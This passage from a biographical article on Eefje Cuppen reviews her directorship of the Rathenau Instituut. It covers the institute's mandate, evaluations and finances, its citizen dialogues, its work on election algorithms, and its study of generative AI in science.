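Much of what Cuppen has published as a professor since becoming director is about fairness. Leiden University lists a 2024 article, written with Sander ten Caat and Nynke van Uffelen, on what keeps migrants in The Hague from participating in the energy transition. She also co-supervised two doctorates at TU Delft, one by van de Grift (2024), whose thesis *Beyond the public* is about disputes over renewable energy, and one by Rodhouse (2025).

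*Waarom energiemodellen rechtvaardiger moeten worden* ("Why energy models must become fairer"; Cuppen, Jhagroe and colleagues, 2025) discusses the computer models that governments use to plan the energy transition. Such a model might calculate the cheapest order in which to renovate the houses in a district. The people who build a model have to choose what to include, and they mostly include technical and economic factors. As a result, some options drop out before anyone has discussed them, yet officials sometimes treat the results as neutral.

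One of their cases shows how this can go wrong. A municipality had picked an area for wind turbines, using feasibility scans and a first environmental impact assessment, before it consulted residents. Participants discovered that the calculations left out some homes. The consultancy knew about these homes, but its models could not handle buildings made of wood and steel. Their residents felt like second-class citizens. Other participants began recalculating every analysis that the municipality, the developer or the consultancy presented. For months they asked for a proper new risk analysis. They received it two weeks before the process ended, and it turned out to matter for health and safety. The project ran into delays and problems with its permit.

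The critics had found an error with real consequences, which is the kind of knowledge Cuppen expects from conflict. But residents could have pointed out the missing homes before the first calculation, without a year and a half of distrust. The case is therefore at least as good an argument for early participation as for conflict.

Cuppen and her co-authors are trying out such early participation in north-east Utrecht, where the residents' energy group Griftstroom and the municipality are planning how to heat homes without natural gas. The researchers first agreed with both parties on what to model, including indicators of fairness such as how the plan divides the burdens. Next, an online consultation asks all residents of the district to choose between policy options under the constraints that policymakers face, such as a limited budget. The researchers then build the model and discuss its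 results with everyone involved. The model is meant to give people a structured way to talk about fairness rather than determine what is fair.

This process is part of a municipality's actual planning, unlike the Biomass Dialogue, so it comes closer to the anchoring Cuppen called for in her lecture. Cuppen and colleagues conclude that the Utrecht case shows the approach can work and that it should become standard. That conclusion was premature, because at the end of 2025 they were still on the second of four steps and had not yet built the model.

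### What the Rathenau Instituut is

The Rathenau Instituut is a public body in The Hague with more than fifty staff, including social scientists, physicists, philosophers and legal experts, according to EPTA's *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*. EPTA is the network of organisations that do technology assessment for European parliaments.

The institute began in 1986 as the Nederlandse Organisatie voor Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek (NOTA), an organisation for technology assessment. In 1994 the government renamed it after Rathenau, who had chaired an advisory group on the social effects of microelectronics and argued for technology assessment in 1980. Its legal basis is a ministerial decree, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingsbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009).

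Under this decree the institute has two tasks. It contributes to public debate and political judgement on issues that arise from science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal aspects. This work is mainly for both houses of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament, though the explanatory note also mentions the cabinet and society at large. Since 2005 the institute has also studied how the research system works, including what it produces and how its organisation affects its performance. It provides this information to the cabinet, parliament and the scientific world, whether or not they have asked for it.

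The institute is not a separate legal entity. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) manages it, employs its director and staff, and passes on its government funding, but must guarantee that it can work independently. A board of up to nine people decides on a work programme every two years. It must first consult the academy, the minister and the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an advisory body. The minister then gives an opinion on the programme, and the board must report how it took this into account, but the decree does not require the minister's approval.

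The 2009 decree strengthened the institute's independence from the academy. The board now nominates its own new members, a task that previously belonged to the academy and the WRR, and the minister appoints them. If the institute and the academy disagree about the institute's independence, either can turn to the minister, who may appoint a mediator to give binding advice. The decree has no similar procedure for disputes with the minister, who could also revise it, as in 2009. The institute's independence from the government therefore depends partly on the minister's restraint.

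### The 2022 appointment

The previous director, Melanie Peters, died in 2021, and Henk de Jong led the institute in the interim. Leiden University announced Cuppen's appointment in June 2022 in *Eefje Cuppen New Director Rathenau Instituut*, and she started on 1 October. According to the Rathenau Instituut, an appointments committee that included staff members unanimously nominated her, and the boards of the institute and the academy then made the decision together.

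Maria Henneman, who chaired the institute's board, said Cuppen understood what the institute stands for and was good at communicating what science and technology can contribute to society. She also thought Cuppen's research fitted the institute's work, because it was about how participation can draw attention to a wide range of values, knowledge and interests and so give solutions a firmer basis. Cuppen said she had followed the institute since her student days and admired its research and its role in putting social issues around technology on the agenda. She expected this role to become more important as technology affects daily life more deeply.

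Cuppen's approach matched the institute's work more closely than her subjects did. She had written mostly about energy and the environment, while the institute's four themes for 2021 and 2022 included "Digital Society" and "Democratic Information Society". As director, she would have to apply her ideas about participation and conflict to technologies she had rarely studied.

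## Directing the Rathenau Instituut, October 2022 to December 2026

On 14 November 2024, two years after becoming director, Cuppen gave a lecture on what the institute is for. In *Waardevolle meerstemmigheid* ("The value of many voices"), Cuppen (2024) asked what it takes for science, technology and innovation to help with society's problems in a way that lets society's different voices be heard.

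She did not think innovation does this automatically. Affordable solar panels made local ownership of energy possible, and protests against the COVID pass made people aware of the values at stake in digital monitoring. But in research with Rodhouse and others, she had found that established interests dominate hydrogen development and leave citizens little room. People can also use science to prevent change. In the disputes over tobacco and global warming, some kept citing science to sow doubt after researchers had reached a consensus.

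Cuppen wants value diversity (*waardendiversiteit*) to guide the development of technology. By this she means the range of things different groups consider important. Innovation policy, for example, affects a country's competitive position but also people's freedom to make choices about their own surroundings. Conflict shows which of these things matter to whom. She gave three reasons to embrace it, much as in her 2018 article on energy projects: it is a form of political involvement, it shows how people see an issue, and dealing with it early can increase support for a decision.

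She thought this could also speed up decisions, but she gave no example. Her study of onshore wind had found a year earlier that conflicts became more intense even as institutions adapted. If, as her remark about sowing doubt suggests, some people keep a controversy alive on purpose, conflict can also cause confusion, and she did not explain how an official should tell a manufactured dispute from an honest one.

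### The four-domain model and the power of expectations

The institute uses its governance ecosystem model to find out where some values get too little attention as a technology develops. Cuppen credited the model to her colleagues, and it goes back to *Opwaarderen* (2017), a report on digital society by Kool, Timmer, Royakkers and van Est. The model divides the system in which technology develops into four domains: science and technology, law and regulation, society, and politics and policy. Each domain has several levels, from local to global. People in each domain favour certain values and encourage or hold back technologies accordingly, so researchers have to look at all four domains and how they affect each other.

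One of Cuppen's examples was a heat network that is profitable only if every household in the neighbourhood joins. Its engineers may have limited people's freedom of choice before a council has discussed it. In a 2017 report, the institute had used the model to propose changes in each domain, such as stronger supervisory bodies, a broader public debate and legal protection of human rights. Cuppen said the report contributed to the creation of a parliamentary committee for digital affairs and to the emphasis on public values in Dutch digital policy. Her lecture contains no evidence for this claim about her own institute. The model is best understood as a checklist that helps researchers notice a domain they have overlooked, but it doesn't help them decide which values should prevail.

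Cuppen also argued that expectations about a technology influence how it develops. The scientists, experts and policymakers who work on it largely determine what everyone expects of it. Their expectations attract people and money, which makes some futures more likely than others. Citizens who get a say only once the technology exists therefore have fewer options to choose from. This is a good argument for asking them early, though high expectations do not always lead to success. The Barendrecht project failed despite the government's high hopes for carbon storage.

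### When the institute takes sides

Cuppen said she had taken her independence for granted as a scientist, but at the institute it needed attention every day, in decisions about whom to work with, which words to use and which invitations to accept. People sometimes press the institute to take a position in a controversy. She thought that, given its mission, it was often more valuable not to, but admitted that she did not always find this easy. In her view, recognising and connecting different perspectives takes more courage than joining a bubble of people who share the same values.

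Yet she took several positions in the same lecture. She said that care, education and government services depend on a few large technology companies, and that this brings great risks. The institute, she said, argues for reducing this dependence, for instance by developing public infrastructure. She also said that more money would not solve the problems of Dutch universities unless the system changed, at a time when the universities were strongly objecting to announced budget cuts.

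She reasoned that the institute should intervene wherever the four domains have blind spots, and that the right intervention differs by subject. With new biomedical technology, its researchers ask patient organisations what matters to them and tell scientists. Where a few companies make most of the choices, other people's values have little influence, so reducing dependence on those companies makes room for value diversity. If this is right, the institute can take sides on who gets a say and stay neutral on what they should decide. Cuppen did not put it in these words, but this reading is the most sympathetic way to reconcile her statements.

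Some of the institute's work fits this distinction well. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), describes 2024 advice to take the decision on radioactive waste in steps, involve society and start soon. For *Holland's Next Embryo Model* (2025), Verra, van Dijk and Edelenbosch analysed conversations with more than 600 people, many of them at festivals, about structures that scientists grow from stem cells to resemble embryos. Politicians mostly discussed how to balance protecting the embryo against scientific progress. The visitors also cared about why the research is done, under what conditions, and how the models will eventually be used. Festival visitors are a poor sample for estimating how many people hold a view, but they can raise concerns that politicians have missed.

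The digital work fits less well. *Koers zetten richting digitale autonomie* (2025), by Quirine van Eeden, Bart Karstens and Mariëtte van Huijstee, sets out how policymakers and software buyers can become less dependent. Van Huijstee said in a television interview that dependence makes it harder for Dutch society to steer by its own values, which is close to Cuppen's argument. But a school may reasonably prefer a cheap American service that works well, and whether autonomy is worth the extra cost is itself a dispute about values. Other recommendations concern outcomes more directly. In a 2025 report on neurotechnology, Van Baalen, Edelenbosch and colleagues called for European protection of the data that devices collect from people's brains. Linda Kool and Bo Hijstek wanted the government to let people record whether they agree to being recreated as a chatbot after death.

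Dependence on American companies has since become less controversial. The coalition agreement of January 2026 stated that digital dependence had become too great and that the government had to take control, as the Rathenau Instituut noted in its response. This makes the institute's advice more likely to have an effect, but agreeing with the government does not make the institute neutral either. Even in their foreword to the institute's *Werkprogramma 2025-2026*, Cuppen and board chair Maria Henneman ask how the state can encourage people to put social goals first when they develop technology, which assumes that those goals should come first.

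None of this contradicts Cuppen, who said "many cases", not all. But she gave no criterion for predicting when the institute will recommend something and when it will only report what people think, so an outsider cannot easily check whether it applies the same standard to embryos and to software.

### Evaluation and organisation

Independent evaluators assess the institute's work every five years. The committee that covered 2017 to 2022, led by Buitendijk, found the institute too reticent. Cuppen was director for only the last three months of that period. The board responded in the Rathenau Instituut's *Bestuurlijke reactie evaluatierapport* (2023) on 1 November 2023, the day the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, received the evaluation. Dijkgraaf then summarised the findings for parliament in the Ministerie van OCW's *Aanbieding evaluatierapport Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023).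 The annual report refers to an evaluation in 2024, which is probably this one.

The committee was very positive about the quality and influence of the work, but noticed that the institute stayed out of public debate to protect its independence and neutrality. It thought the staff knew enough to speak publicly more often as independent interpreters of the news, and the institute promised to do so. Cuppen could accept this advice and still defend restraint a year later, because interpreting a controversy doesn't require taking sides.

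The committee made six other recommendations, according to the Ministerie van OCW. The institute should describe its influence in words as well as numbers, define public values more clearly, do more to bring together existing research, draw more attention to its work on open science, clarify internal roles, and align its planning with the five-yearly evaluations. In its own research, the institute could study what different groups think about science and technology, which suited Cuppen's interests. The institute insisted on keeping room for original research.

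The institute then extended its programme lines from two years to six, with a review every two years to see whether they need adjusting. Dijkgraaf had no objection to longer programmes but wanted to stay informed about short-term plans. Six sounding-board groups replaced a single council for the whole programme. A board member chairs each group, which also includes "critical friends" from outside. One group already existed, and nearly all the others first met at the end of 2025. Every two years, outside scientists and people who use the institute's work will also judge the quality of a selection of its reports and other products.

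The board says the new programmes are more focused and therefore more influential. It cites new policy on radioactive waste research and the frequent use of the embryo work in parliamentary debates. These examples are plausible, but the board was judging an organisation it oversees, and the first quality review was not due until early 2026. The board's vice-chair in 2025 was Behnam Taebi, Cuppen's former colleague on the RESPONSE programme.

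### Money

The institute has grown under Cuppen. The table gives its income in thousands of euros, from its annual report, with the shares of total income added.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic grant from the education ministry | 4,972 | 5,302 | 5,668 | 6,021 |
| External funding | 631 | 813 | 771 | 1,096 |
| Other income | 5 | 21 | 64 | 26 |
| Total income | 5,608 | 6,135 | 6,503 | 7,143 |
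| External funding as a share of the basic grant | 13% | 15% | 14% | 18% |
| External funding as a share of total income | 11% | 13% | 12% | 15% |

Income rose by 27% in three years, without adjusting for inflation, and about two-thirds of the increase came from the basic grant. The institute reports that external funding in 2025 was 18% of the basic grant. It limits this funding to 20% of the grant, which would be roughly a sixth of total income. Spending was €7.27 million in 2025, slightly more than income.

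External funding grew fastest, by 74%. It comes from the EU, ministries, research funders and others, and includes payments for staff on secondment. Before accepting a project, the institute checks that the work fits its legal tasks and that it will be free to publish. A client can still influence which questions the researchers ask, even if it can't change the answers. The researchers do seem to keep some distance from those who request studies. In *Signalen voor de toekomst*, a report requested by the intelligence service AIVD on how digital technology may change human contact over ten years, they advised the legislature to limit the use of new data sources and clarify supervision of the intelligence services.

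### Citizens on the digital future

At the interior ministry's request, the institute is holding dialogues about the digital future across the country between 2025 and 2027, on the themes of social relationships, democratic society and the living environment. The institute started the programme because people from different backgrounds hardly ever discuss what part emerging technology should play in their lives, according to its *Methodologie bij het rapport 'Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?'* (2026). Without such conversations, politicians have little basis for steering that technology.

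In 2025 the institute organised two citizens' panels on digital technology and democracy, one for people from Noord-Holland and Utrecht and one for people from Friesland and Flevoland. About fifty people came to the second panel, in the Frisian town of Lemmer, and discussed how digital technology could help democracy instead of harming it. The panels are part of a programme that also covers whether a digital judge would be desirable and how people can avoid encountering only views like their own. Other sessions take place at schools, in community centres and with interest groups.

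The Rathenau Instituut's report on social relationships, *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* (2026) ("How many pixels is a hug?"), came first. It is meant to help policymakers understand which changes in daily life people would welcome and which worry them. Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* that project leader Willemine Willems, taking stock in September 2026, found "a lot of unease and resistance". The institute wants policymakers to take these concerns seriously.

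These conversations are invited participation, which Cuppen criticised in 2018. A ministry requested them and the institute chose the questions. They avoid one of the faults she found in energy projects, because they take place before anyone has settled on a particular application. But a digital judge is still a remote prospect for most people, who may not yet know what they think of one. The institute offers the results to ministries and parliament, a weaker link to decisions than Cuppen called for in her inaugural lecture.

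Cuppen seems aware of such problems. In December 2025 she and senior researcher Vincent Lagendijk led a discussion in Brussels with European scientific advisory bodies about what an institute should and should not organise dialogues for, and how to draw conclusions from them.

### Recommendation algorithms and elections

In September 2025 parliament's committee for digital affairs proposed asking the institute to study whether recommendation algorithms, which select the posts and videos that social media users see, could help influence elections. Someone who wants to help a candidate might, for instance, use fake accounts to make posts look popular, so that the algorithm shows them to more people. Institute researcher Luuk Ex told RTL Nieuws that fake accounts may give users of X a distorted picture of politicians and issues.

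The institute sent its first findings to parliament after the October elections. It reported that researchers, journalists and politicians can hardly establish whether there was coordinated interference unless they have internal data from platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It therefore told members of parliament that they could ask the large platforms to publish their own evaluations of the elections.

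This neither confirms nor rules out interference. The advice is also modest, since a platform that evaluates itself has an interest in finding few problems, and outsiders would still need the underlying data to check the evaluation. Before the election, Wouter Nieuwenhuizen and van Eeden had gone further in de Volkskrant, urging regulators, the media and scientists to monitor the platforms together.

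Parliament had also asked for a study of online tracking, the collection of data about what people do on the internet. In *De prijs van gratis internet* (2025), Das, Wals and colleagues describe alternatives to tracking, such as ads based on a website's content instead of the visitor's profile. The junior minister for digital affairs, Eddie van Marum, replied that he took their concerns seriously.

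### Cuppen's own statements

Cuppen has said little in public about AI herself. In the 2024 lecture she mentioned algorithms that discriminate against certain groups as an example of values built into a technology. In May 2025 she and Rinie van Est, a research coordinator at the institute, wrote an opinion article in the Nederlands Dagblad in response to new American policy on fossil fuels and AI. Their position was about technology in general more than AI. They argued that governments in a strong democracy should promote and regulate technology in the public interest, considering both its good and bad effects. They wanted a stronger democracy so that the energy and digital transitions would be humane and environmentally friendly.

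Van Est was more specific in a 2025 article on AI in the electricity sector, written with Irene Niet of Eindhoven University of Technology. They wrote that AI could make the grid more efficient, but warned that it also uses a lot of energy and might make grid operators dependent on American or Chinese companies. They advised national regulators to require transparent systems that are open to public control and can work with other systems.

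As director, Cuppen has spoken more often about science. On national radio in July 2025 she presented a survey of nearly 8,400 people by Slief, Demirel and colleagues, who found that average trust in science had risen slightly in four years, from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10. Trust had changed more at the extremes, as the group with little trust had grown from about 10% to 15% and the group with very high trust from almost 21% to 34%.

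Cuppen signed the foreword to the annual report as director in 2026. The Rathenau Instituut's *Prof. dr. ir. Eefje Cuppen* also lists her as director, and as a supervisory board member of a Dutch platform for citizen participation.

### Generative AI in science

The institute's largest recent study of AI ran from June 2025 to October 2026, according to EPTA's *AI and Science*, and examined how generative AI, such as ChatGPT, changes scientific knowledge, quality control and the skills researchers need. In March 2026 the Rathenau Instituut told parliament in *Wetenschapsbeleid onder druk* (2026) that agreements on generative AI were one of five challenges for science policy in the coming cabinet period.

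Dutch discussions of generative AI in science had mostly concerned current uses, so the institute looked further ahead. It drew up desired futures for science with generative AI, weighing faster and richer research against energy use, technological dependence and social exploitation (Rathenau Instituut, 2026). Participants in a dialogue on 31 March 2026 then worked back from a desired future to the policies it would require (Rathenau Instituut, *Beleidsinterventies voor wenselijke inzet van GenAI in het wetenschapssysteem van de toekomst*, 2026). Like the Biomass Dialogue, this process moved from broad visions to concrete options.

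Participants at one table discussed a scenario in which AI had thoroughly changed science by 2040. Researchers would communicate with each other in one layer of the publication system, and AI models would do so in another. The order of authors on an article would lose its meaning, so researchers would need other forms of recognition. Funders would pay for building and maintaining data, infrastructure and models instead of for people and projects. The participants suggested that the education ministry take the lead in developing a shared vision, according to the Rathenau Instituut (2026).

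For *AI in de wetenschap 5*, published on 8 October 2026, the Rathenau Instituut also interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists about their use of AI, which seemed to be radically changing even the theoretical sciences.

The final report, *Regie over AI in de wetenschap* ("Control over AI in science"), appeared that autumn. Monterie (2026) reported in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* that Dutch experts disagree sharply about what role generative AI should play. In one scenario for 2040, scientists make only limited use of it and the law bans irresponsible use. At the other extreme, technology is central and the Netherlands organises science in a fundamentally different way. The experts therefore disagree partly about what science is for, and better information about the technology won't settle that.

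The institute welcomes guidelines that specify which uses are acceptable and what requirements AI models must meet. It had urgently called for them, warning that misuse damages the reliability of knowledge and trust in science, according to Ad Valvas' *Rathenau Institute warns against irresponsible use of AI in science* (2026). But the researchers think rules for AI are not enough, because academic careers, research funding and scientific publishing were already overburdened and AI adds to the strain. For example, an author who can write articles faster adds to the workload of a journal that already has too few reviewers.

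They therefore want administrators and policymakers to make choices on seven themes:

- scientific integrity
- the training of researchers
- the publication system
- funding instruments
- recognition and rewards for academics
- relations between science, society and business
- technological infrastructure

These choices include whether science should speed up or slow down, how closely it should work with companies, and whether to invest in infrastructure nationally or at European level. The researchers want decisions soon, because otherwise there may be nothing left to choose. Setting out these questions, as Monterie describes them doing, is a useful way to bring a disagreement into the open, but someone must still decide between the experts. The lecture's point about expectations also applies here, since the division the study found is mainly among experts.
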